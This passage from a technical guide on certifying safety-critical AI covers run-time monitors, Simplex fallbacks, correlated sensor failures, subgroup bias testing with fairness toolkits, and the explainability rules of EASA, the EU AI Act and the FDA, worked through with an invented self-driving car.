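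A monitor can also raise an alarm when the network's own confidence is low. But *GURU* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the data change, which is when the applicant needs them most. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises against treating a confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

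Adelard also warns against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution inputs. These monitors learn what is normal from training data, so they have many of the same problems as the network. Adelard suggests narrowing the operating domain to conditions that a simple device can check, or changing the surroundings, for example by installing lights and a light meter. The invented car maker can't light every street, but it could take the first approach by fitting a rain sensor.

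### Checking the outputs

A monitor can also check whether the network's outputs are plausible. In the invented car, it could raise an alarm when a pedestrian appears to be five metres tall or vanishes from one frame to the next. This check cannot help if the network never detects the pedestrian, because there is no output to check.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then labelled her a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown" in turn. The tracking software never determined where she was heading. A monitor that compared the labels over time could have flagged the changes, but it would have saved her only if the car had then slowed down.

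Output checks are much stronger when the applicant knows the right answer in advance. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for collision avoidance in which a table of corrections overrides the network wherever it is wrong. For the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, the table covers roughly 800,000 of 36 million situations. A less accurate network needs a bigger table, but the combined system is no less safe, so the researchers could choose the network's design purely to save memory. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons did best. Each answer takes about 46 microseconds on a workstation processor, and the system updates once per second.

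The guarantee between grid points is weaker than that of an earlier safety net, which came with a proof that the network agreed with the table across continuous regions. But that proof covered only fixed speeds and a single time value. The new system also rounds where the original collision-avoidance tables interpolate between grid points, so the two can give different advice in flight.

### Handing over to a simpler function

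Most applicants have no table of right answers, but some can define a boundary that the system must not cross. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to work by Sha in 2001, a complex component runs the system while a decision module monitors the system's distance from that boundary. If the system gets too close, the module switches control to a simpler, verified fallback.

For example, an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed area might fly at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that needs half a second to take over and can then slow it by 4 metres per second squared. The aircraft travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres before it stops. The decision module must switch to the fallback at least 60 metres from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and navigation error. If those figures are right, the aircraft stays inside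 the area, whatever the network commands, and the applicant needs strong evidence only for the navigation, the decision module and the fallback.

The standards body ASTM (2021) calls this run-time assurance. Its practice F3269 for aircraft presents it as an alternative or addition to the evidence usually gathered at design time. The FAA's *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reports work from September 2021 to September 2024 on verification methods, run-time assurance and contingency management. It concludes that using AI safely in critical systems still needs significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes, and it recommends AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. The report supports the approach in principle, but an applicant would still have to agree the details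 with the FAA.

The simple parts often limit how useful the whole system is. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. Designers normally forbid a monitor to use the network's outputs, because an error in the network could then disable the monitor too. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which a monitor can use those outputs and still keep its safety guarantee. An applicant relying on this result has to show that its own system meets those conditions.

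### Trusting the model or trusting its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to assuring a system that contains AI. The "trustworthiness" approach seeks confidence in the model itself, through careful training, testing and analysis. The "dependability" approach places little or no trust in the model and relies on guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby see these as the ends of a spectrum and prefer to stay near the dependability end, because they think nobody understands learned models well enough to justify claims of very low failure rates.

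Relying on a guard in this way is justified only if the applicant can assure the guard by conventional means. The guard that keeps the aircraft in its fixed area meets this condition, because ordinary navigation equipment can determine the aircraft's position. The condition is harder to meet for a self-driving car. Ordinary software can check that a planned manoeuvre avoids every person and vehicle on a list, but a learned perception system usually makes the list. If that system misses a pedestrian, the check will not reject a path that hits them.

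Bloomfield and Rushby reply by proposing layers like those in a nuclear plant, which has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in to keep the plant within safe limits, and a simple shutdown system that provides the safety guarantee. In a car, the main learned system would drive. A second learned system, with different sensors or training, would only detect obstacles, without identifying them. A conventionally engineered emergency brake would back up both. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for the second system, which is meant to keep emergency stops tolerably rare. For example, if the main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car hard. The second system could avoid this stop by changing lanes earlier.

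The guarantee still comes entirely from the emergency brake, which has to recognise every dangerous situation without learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that forward collisions are not the only hazard, and cite American Automobile Association tests in which current automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Their reply therefore deals better with unnecessary emergency stops than with the original problem. They also suggest changing the task, which may be the better answer where possible. For example, a shuttle bus on its own track does not need sophisticated perception.

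The hypothetical car's radar is a conventional guard only if ordinary software interprets its echoes. If the maker instead trained a second network on radar data, and labelled that data automatically with the camera network, any pedestrian the camera network missed would also be missing from the radar network's training labels.

### Failures that the camera and radar share

Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and no feasible test can establish independence at that level. Identical copies are even less independent because they contain the same software faults. *GURU* notes that the established defence in nuclear control systems is to use different designs.

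The hypothetical manufacturer allowed its camera network to miss 2% of pedestrians and assumed the radar would miss 5% of the ones the camera missed. It now tests both sensors together on 3,000 encounters in heavy rain.

| | Radar detects | Radar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 2,808 | 132 | 2,940 |
| Camera misses | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |

In separate tests, the camera misses 2% of pedestrians and the radar misses 5%, which would meet the 0.1% limit if their misses were independent. But the radar misses 18 of the 60 people the camera misses, or 30%, so the system fails in 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of encounters, six times the limit. Independent sensors would have shared about three misses (5% of 60), and the chance of 18 or more would be far below one in a million. To meet the limit without improving the radar, the camera network could miss only 0.33%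 of pedestrians in heavy rain.

Averaging over the weather can hide the problem even if the sensors fail independently in each kind of weather. Suppose that in dry conditions each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians, and that in heavy rain, which accounts for a tenth of encounters, the camera misses 11% and the radar 30%. The overall miss rates are 2% and 3.9%, and multiplying them gives a joint miss rate of 0.078%, which meets the limit. The actual joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.30, or about 0.34%.

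To find shared failures, the maker has to run both sensors on the same encounters, count the joint misses and report each condition separately. If 2,995 independent encounters produce no joint miss, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 0.1%. The maker also has to establish independently of both sensors that a pedestrian was there, because a log that starts recording when either sensor detects someone will never contain a joint miss. It should therefore use dummies whose positions it records separately, or have people review continuous video.

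Engineers can also test directly for shared causes of failure by spraying both sensors with mud, interrupting a common power supply or delaying a common clock signal, then checking whether both fail. Such tests can't prove independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby accept that applicants can gain modest confidence in it and find signs that it is lacking.

### When a monitor earns credit

If a network fails at a rate p and the monitor catches a share d of those failures in time, the remaining failure rate is p × (1 − d). The three runway monitors caught 48% of the network's errors, so they roughly halved the rate, which is a small gain for an applicant whose tests fall short by a factor of a thousand. The assessor should also expect the evidence for the monitor to match the severity of the harm it is meant to prevent. If an applicant argues that its network needs only level D evidence because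 a monitor catches the dangerous errors, the monitor needs evidence at the stricter level that would otherwise apply to the network.

The need to act in time rules out many responses. At 50 km/h, the invented car needs 18 metres to stop and covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, which is too short for a driver to notice an alarm, understand it and brake. Switching off the automatic brake is unsafe if the driver is relying on it, and stopping suddenly on a motorway may cause a rear-end crash. A heavy-rain monitor would have to act before any pedestrian appears, perhaps by limiting the car's speed. Adelard points out that a conventional system can seldom take over from an AI component, because if one could do the job, the applicant would probably have used it instead. The AI component is therefore likely to hand over to a person, and the applicant has to show that the person has time to act.

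False alarms can also make a monitor useless. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, and drivers will soon ignore it. Requiring several rejections in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a trial project on weld radiographs, where a false alarm means extra work and a missed defect could lead to a leak. ONR's views in the paper are not a formal regulatory position. ONR finds that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails, and sees signs that suitable architectures may allow applicants to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. It also suggests starting with strict controls where the AI's reliability is uncertain, and relaxing them only if operating experience shows they are more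 burdensome than necessary.

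## Testing for bias between groups

An average can hide a large difference between groups, so the applicant counts failures separately for each group. Several free toolkits do the arithmetic, but the applicant still has to decide which rate to compare, how large a gap to accept and where to find enough people in each group.

### What "bias" can mean

Engineers and lawyers use "bias" for several different problems, so a document titled "bias analysis" may cover any of them. In statistics, the bias of a learning method is E[f̂(x)] − f(x), the difference between its average estimate over many possible training sets and the true value. If networks trained on different samples place pedestrians half a metre too far away on average, the method is biased, though it may treat everyone alike. People also call a dataset biased when it doesn't represent real use. Unfair bias means that the system works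 worse for one group, or treats its members worse, without a good reason.

Each of these can occur without the others. A training set with the right share of children can still produce a network that misses children more often than adults, because children are smaller and more often step out from behind parked cars. Adding extra children might fix this, but it would make the data less representative. EASA deals with statistical error and unrepresentative data under learning assurance, and reserves "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" for effects on individuals and groups of people. A report on data coverage is therefore not evidence about fairness, even if its title contains the word "bias".

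### The rules in aviation and EU law

Under Objective ET-04 in Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, applicants should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in datasets and trained models where it could harm performance and safety. As a means of compliance, EASA anticipates a policy, procedure or similar control that makes developers aware of the problem. EASA gives no metric, threshold or list of groups, so an applicant could follow this suggestion by running a training course without counting errors by group.

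The rules EASA is drafting may go further. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* presents wording that covers unfair bias "during the operations involving the AI-based system" without limiting it to effects on performance and safety, though EASA could still restore that limit in the final text. Under the wording Waller presents, a rostering tool that gave one group of cabin crew the worst shifts would be a problem even if no flight became less safe. The slides also report a survey of 231 aviation professionals, in which 82.7% saw a need to regulate AI that assigns crews to flights.

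The AI Act is more specific about data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Other articles add duties that are easy to overlook:

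- Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, and to test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.
- Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups, when appropriate.

None of these articles sets a limit on the gap between groups, and the European standard on bias that might do so is still a draft. For aircraft and cars, the duties also have to take effect through sector law. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links ET-04 to Article 10, so subgroup results that an aircraft maker collects now should still be useful when the aviation rules are introduced.

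### What the toolkits calculate

Most fairness toolkits offer the same few metrics. Let Y = 1 mean that the thing to be detected is present, such as a pedestrian or a tumour. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system reports it, and let A be the person's group. Three common definitions of fairness are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.
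- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Demographic parity compares how often the system reports something in each group, whether or not the reports are right, so it is a poor choice for most safety functions. If a disease affects 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones, a perfect test reports it five times as often in the older group and fails demographic parity.

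Equal opportunity compares detection rates between groups, and therefore miss rates. Equalised odds also compares false-alarm rates, which suits a diagnostic device because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The false-alarm comparison has no meaning for a pedestrian detector, because when the network reports a pedestrian on an empty road, there is no person to assign to an age group. If every encounter in the test includes a pedestrian, demographic parity and equal opportunity give the same figure, so a supplier can report it under either name.

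Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, calculates a chosen metric for each group and reports the difference or ratio between the highest and lowest values. By default, its equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps, one in detection rates and one in false-alarm rates.

AIF360, from IBM, compares an "unprivileged" group (u) with a "privileged" one (p). With TPR for the detection rate and FPR for the false-alarm rate, one of its metrics is:

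average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR_u − FPR_p) + (TPR_u − TPR_p)]

This formula can hide bias. Suppose a device detects a disease 5 percentage points less often in women than in men, and its false alarm rate is 5 points higher for women. The device is worse for women in both respects, but the two differences cancel and the formula gives zero. AIF360 also has a version that uses absolute values, so the differences can't cancel. Reporting the two differences separately is safer still.

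Aequitas, developed at the University of Chicago, divides each group's error rate by a reference group's. By default, it accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

All three toolkits take a table with one row per case, so the invented car maker first has to convert its camera results into a table of encounters, each with the pedestrian's group and whether the network detected the person in time. The rule for what counts as a detection can itself create a gap between groups. Many benchmarks require the network's box to overlap the true box by at least 50%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the network's box is 3 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 13/19, or 68%, for an adult 16 pixels wide, but 5/11, or 45%, for a child 8 pixels wide. The benchmark then counts the child as missed, although the car would have braked.

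### A network that passes while missing children

The invented maker tests its camera network on 10,000 encounters. The network misses 90 of 9,000 adults and 60 of 1,000 children.

| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate of at most 2% | 150 / 10,000 | 1.5%: passes |
| Four-fifths rule applied to detection rates | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.95: passes |
| Equal opportunity difference within ±0.1, the range in IBM's AIF360 demonstration | 0.94 − 0.99 | −0.05: passes |
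| Aequitas ratio of miss rates | 0.06 / 0.01 | 6: fails |
| Miss rate of at most 2% in each group | 1% and 6% | Children fail |

Children make up a tenth of the encounters but 40% of the people missed. Chance does not plausibly explain this, since the 95% interval for the children's miss rate runs from about 4.6% to 7.7%. Even with the radar, if it misses 5% of the children that the camera misses, the whole system fails in 0.3% of encounters with children, three times its 0.1% limit. The radar might miss more than that, because a small body reflects less.

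The network passes the four-fifths rule because the rule compares two detection rates that are both close to 1. The children's detection rate would have to fall below 0.8 × 0.99 = 79.2% for the network to fail, so the network could miss a fifth of all children and still pass. When the same tolerance is applied to miss rates, the network fails. For a safety function, the maker should therefore compare how often the harmful event occurs in each group and set a maximum rate for each. The ratio is a useful additional warning, but when failures are very rare, a large ratio may reflect only two or three cases.

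### The World Privacy Forum's review

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, trace how programmers turned the rule into a general fairness test. In June 2023, the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law described it as a check at the start of an investigation and warned that smaller differences can also be unlawful. Software packages nevertheless apply the 80% figure outside hiring and outside the United States.

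Kaye and Dixon's review for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, covered more than 30 governance tools and related guidance documents from 13 national jurisdictions, along with research published between 2017 and 2023. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic: the four-fifths rule used out of context, and the explanation methods SHAP and LIME. At least 12 entries in a catalogue run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, did the same.

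The 38% includes tools that only mention one of these measures, so it does not measure how often a tool gave a wrong answer. The research also ended in October 2023, and some tools have probably changed since. Even so, an assessor has good reason not to accept a fairness score just because a government catalogue lists the tool that produced it. Kaye and Dixon describe a better arrangement in Chile's rules for buying public-sector AI, which make the public body, not the vendor, responsible for choosing suitable metrics. In certification, the applicant can similarly agree the metric with the assessor before running the test.

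### Small groups and overlapping groups

If the maker's test includes 50 encounters with wheelchair users and the network detects them all, the maker can claim only that the miss rate for wheelchair users is at most 5.8%, at 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule used earlier for the whole test. To claim a miss rate of at most 2%, it needs 149 such encounters without a miss. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of encounters, the maker would need about 30,000 encounters in random driving to meet 149 of them. It can instead recruit wheelchair users for the test and weight the results, as it does with extra night cases.

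Testing more groups makes it more likely that a good network will fail in at least one group, and that a group with too high a miss rate will pass by chance. If the maker applies its plan of 1,000 encounters and up to 12 misses to ten separate groups, a network with a true miss rate of 1% in each passes all ten only about 9% of the time, compared with 79% for a single group. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of 20 groups below 5%, the maker would need 297 encounters without a miss in each group instead of 149. It should choose the groups and the plan before testing, because otherwise it could drop a group with poor results afterwards.

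Groups also overlap, so a network can look fair on each characteristic separately while being unfair to people with a particular combination of characteristics. Kaye and Dixon call this "fairness gerrymandering", a term from the research literature. The table shows invented miss rates for a test with equal numbers of people in each of the four combinations.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Both |
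|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Children | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Both | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Every total meets the 2% limit, but the network misses 3% of darker-skinned adults and 3% of lighter-skinned children.

A maker cannot test every combination of groups and conditions. Two age groups, three skin-tone groups, two sexes, and day or night already make 24 combinations, and testing 149 encounters in each would take 3,576 encounters. It is more practical for the maker to start from the hazard analysis and test the combinations that have a physical reason to be difficult, such as people with dark skin and dark clothing at night. Software can also search the results for groups on which the system performs poorly that nobody thought to check. But a search through 1,000 combinations will turn up some that look bad by chance, so the maker has to confirm each finding on new encounters.

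### Studies of pedestrian detectors

Evidence fairly consistently shows that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. In *Age and Gender Bias in Pedestrian Detection Algorithms*, Brandão (2019) added age and gender labels to a public set of pedestrian photographs and compared 24 detectors that had done well on a standard benchmark. All 24 had higher miss rates for children than for adults. The average difference in miss rates between men and women was not statistically significant. Some of those detectors predate modern neural networks, so the figures are of limited use today.

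In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (draft 2023, journal version 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight deep-learning pedestrian detectors for bias. They added 20,115 age labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels to 8,311 street images. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. At night, they also missed women significantly more often than men.

The evidence on skin tone is weaker. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had people label pedestrians in a large set of US driving images as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned. Detectors did worse on the darker-skinned group, and neither time of day nor partly hidden figures explained the difference. The 2023 draft by Li and colleagues also reported a 7.5-point gap by skin tone, but the revised version gives age as the main problem and no longer leads with that figure. An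 applicant should test for bias by skin tone without assuming a gap of any particular size.

All these studies tested research models on single images. A car on sale may capture the same person in dozens of frames and may also have radar, so the studies don't give its miss rate. Track tests come closer to measuring it. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, drove three production cars towards an adult dummy on a dark road and varied its clothing. Two of the cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of the runs, and reflective strips like those road workers wear did not help these cars avoid it. Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the result suggests that the maker's list of groups should include occupation and clothing, which a list copied from discrimination law would leave out.

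### Medical devices

Medical regulators have dealt with subgroup performance for longer, and their best-known case is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Dark skin absorbs more of the light, so the device can report a safe level when the patient is short of oxygen. Most oximeters contain no AI, but the statistical problem is the same.

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed new tests in draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to Healthcare Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The previous guidance, from 2013, recommended at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin. The FDA wants researchers to assess skin tone both by eye, on the ten-shade Monk scale, and with an objective colour measurement. This guards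 against two assessors placing the same person in different groups.

A quarter of 150 is 38 people. If the device gave a dangerously wrong reading for none of them, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that it does so for at most 7.6% of people in that group. With two people, the limit would be 78%. (Oximeter studies take many readings from each person and mainly judge average error, for which 38 people are more informative.)

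The FDA would also let manufacturers of existing devices submit new data for review within 30 days, and it proposed an online list of oximeters that had passed (Undark, 2025). In June 2026 the FDA still described the guidance as a draft. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Lipnick and colleagues welcomed the guidance but warned that it might have unintended negative consequences unless it was refined.

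Voluntary recommendations have had a limited effect so far. Sleep Review describes a study, led by Johns Hopkins researchers, that searched FDA clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024 for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. The share of devices tested may be higher, because summaries can omit tests that manufacturers performed. Summaries can also mention skin colour without giving separate results for each group.

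Public records for AI devices have similar gaps. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that 3.6% of 692 device summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices and found that the public summaries for 505 of them reported a clinical performance study. Of those 505 summaries, 145 gave data by sex (about 16% of all 903 devices) and 117 addressed age groups.

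In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which recommends that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups. It is not binding either. But an assessor can ask for more than the public summary contains, and a manufacturer with no subgroup results will struggle to answer. Participant demographics cannot replace those results, because knowing that 12% of a trial's patients were Black, for example, does not tell an assessor how accurate the device was for them.

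### Missing labels and privacy

Street images do not come with the ages of the people in them, so labellers have to estimate those ages. Suppose labellers in the invented test mistake 5% of adults for children and 5% of children for adults. The group labelled "children" then contains 950 children and 450 adults, and its apparent miss rate falls from 6% to 4.4%. Because adults far outnumber children, mislabelling even a small share of them noticeably lowers the miss rate measured for children. The maker can check for this by recruiting some participants whose ages it knows.

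Labels may also be missing for the people who matter most to the test. Li and colleagues had less than a fifth as many skin-tone labels as age labels, presumably because skin is hard to see on small or distant figures. Those figures are also hard to detect, so a comparison limited to people whose skin is visible leaves out many of the hard cases.

Privacy law restricts the collection of some labels. European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include health and racial or ethnic origin but not age or sex. The maker can therefore label children under the ordinary data-protection rules. Labels for skin tone or wheelchair use are more sensitive because they may reveal ethnic origin or health. But without these labels, nobody can count the errors for each group. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) points out that biased AI can harm disabled people.

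The AI Act's answer is Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5) in July 2026. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. All of the following conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
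- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

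The European data-protection authorities had argued in January that such processing should be clearly limited and allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The European Union made the permission available before the high-risk duties start so that providers can use it to prepare.

These safeguards can make certification harder. An assessor may want to repeat the subgroup test, but the applicant may not be allowed to share the labels and may already have deleted them. The applicant could invite the assessor to watch the test and then keep the counts, the code and the labelling instructions, none of which need to identify anyone. Testing a later version of the network might still require new labels. Car and aircraft makers can't assume that Article 4a covers them, because sector law governs their products. Explicit consent from recruited participants may be a safer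 legal basis.

Testers can also measure physical properties instead of personal ones, such as a pedestrian's height in pixels or contrast with the background. This avoids the need for some sensitive labels and gives engineers a clearer idea of what to fix. However, it cannot show whether the people affected mostly belong to one ethnic group, which is what matters under discrimination law. Testers can use explanation tools to look for further properties to measure.

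### Conflicts between metrics

Suppose a diagnostic device detects 90% of cases and raises false alarms in 10% of healthy patients in each of two groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second have the disease, a positive result is correct 69% of the time in the first group but only 32% in the second. A patient in the second group could reasonably call that unfair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that when a condition is more common in one group, an imperfect test cannot have equal miss rates, equal false-alarm rates and equally reliable positive results all at once.

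The hazard analysis usually provides a reason to prefer one fairness metric over others. For automatic braking, the serious harm comes from failing to detect a pedestrian, so the miss rate matters most. For the diagnostic device, the manufacturer can require equal detection rates and tell doctors how reliable a positive result is in each group. Suppliers should choose the metric before seeing the results, because they can nearly always find one that their product passes.

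### Repairs that make the system worse

An applicant can close a gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better. If the invented network missed 6% of adults, as it already does with children, it would satisfy equal opportunity. But it would miss 600 people in the test instead of 150, and it would detect no more children than before. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and criticise fairness methods that permit it.

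A pedestrian detector has no fixed number of detections, so detecting a child need not mean missing an adult. Hiring and lending are different, because people compete for a fixed number of jobs or loans, and defenders of equality constraints can argue that some trade-off is unavoidable there. Setting a maximum miss rate for each group removes the incentive to equalise the groups by making adults less safe, because that does nothing to bring the children's miss rate below 2%.

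Some automated repairs for bias don't suit a camera network. Fairlearn can set a different decision threshold for each group, but applying the right one requires identifying the person's group first. The car would have to classify someone as a child before it had detected anyone. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids this problem but causes more false alarms and unnecessary braking.

Collecting more images of children and retraining is slower but usually better. Kaye and Dixon report that researchers consider it nearly impossible to maximise both accuracy and fairness across groups. Li and colleagues, however, found driving conditions in which detectors were both fairer and more accurate. These findings are compatible because a model trained on poor data can still improve on both measures, even if there is a trade-off between them at the limit of what a model can do.

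Suppose the retrained network misses 11 of 1,000 children and 117 of 9,000 adults in a fresh test. Total misses fall from 150 to 128, and both groups now meet the 2% limit with 95% confidence. But the adults' miss rate has risen from 1% to 1.3%. The maker should report this to the assessor and check whether the extra misses are concentrated in a smaller group, such as adults in wheelchairs, whose height in the image is close to a child's.

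## Using explanation tools as evidence

Error counts can show that a network misses children more often than adults, but not why. The invented network might respond weakly to any small figure, or it might rely on something that mostly adults have, such as long trouser legs. Engineers would fix these faults differently. Explanation tools are supposed to help them find the reason by producing heat maps, scores or short statements about what influenced an output.

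### Who needs an explanation

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development and post-ops explainability gives engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators the technical detail they need about the model. Operational explainability helps the person using the system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, understand how it reached a result well enough to act on it. The table lists the objectives for each audience in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper.

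| Audience | Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, authorities, investigators | EXP-01, EXP-02 | List the people who need explanations, with their expertise, and state what each group needs |
| | EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| | EXP-04 | Make the system indicate how confident it is in its output |
| | EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits |
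| | EXP-08, EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards |
| End users | EXP-10 | Decide what explanation each task-related output needs |
| | EXP-11, EXP-12 | Make explanations clear, and relevant enough for the user to judge the system's decision |
| | EXP-13, EXP-14 | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows |
| | EXP-15, EXP-16 | Set the timing, and provide more detail on request |
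| | EXP-17 | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| | EXP-18, EXP-19 | Train users to respond to the monitors, and warn them of unsafe conditions in time |

Several objectives for engineers and investigators call for monitors and recorders, which are often more useful after an accident than a heat map. EASA wants enough recorded data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, and an airborne system needs a memory unit that survives a crash. Recorded data showed that the Uber car kept changing its label for the woman it killed.

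Under EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to support three goals: a stronger link between inputs and outputs, the detection of remaining bias, and "absence of unintended behaviours". An applicant could easily claim too much under the last. EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite because it considers explanations impractical without confidence in the model's performance.

EXP-17 is the hardest objective to plan for. EASA suggests means of compliance for six of the ten end-user objectives, but not for this one, so the applicant has to work out how to show that an explanation is valid.

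End users' need for explanations depends on how much the system changes their work. EASA sees a need for new explanations from Level 1B, where the AI supports decisions, but not at Level 1A, where the AI only adds to what the person perceives. It sees no benefit in real-time explanations when the situation is time-critical. The driver of the invented car, for example, could not use a heat map in the 1.3 seconds before a collision. EASA also counts training as "latent explainability", because users who know how a system works can often interpret its behaviour themselves.

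### Transparency rules

NPA 2025-07 would turn some of this guidance into specifications. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the NPA puts operational explainability under DS.AI.170, the specification on human-centred design, along with shared situational awareness, task allocation and error management. Waller also shows an ethics item on interaction with AI moving to the explainability group. EASA's stated aim, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, is for operators to understand the system's limitations and intervene safely. If the final text keeps this arrangement, an applicant will probably need user trials as well as a technical report on its explanation method.

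Proposed Issue 3 keeps the two audiences separate, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). The British Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* still reflects an earlier version of EASA's framework, listing explainability as one of four main building blocks.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' group, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out most deep networks, because no current tool makes their processing fully understandable. In a joint paper, ECA and the international pilots' federation also call for "calibrated trust", meaning that pilots should rely on a system only as far as its reliability justifies (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). EASA asks only for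 explanation that suits the safety and operational context, which an applicant can realistically provide.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Neither article names an explanation method, so a provider could comply without producing heat maps.

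*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. The right, set out in Article 86, covers decisions based on Annex III systems, such as those used for credit scoring, so a pedestrian injured by the invented car could not use it.

US medical regulators emphasise describing the device more than explaining single outputs. In joint principles from 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that labelling explain what data the model takes, what its output means and where it is known to perform poorly. Explanations can also affect whether the FDA regulates the software. Under a 2016 law, some decision-support software is exempt if clinicians can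 independently review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

### How the main tools work

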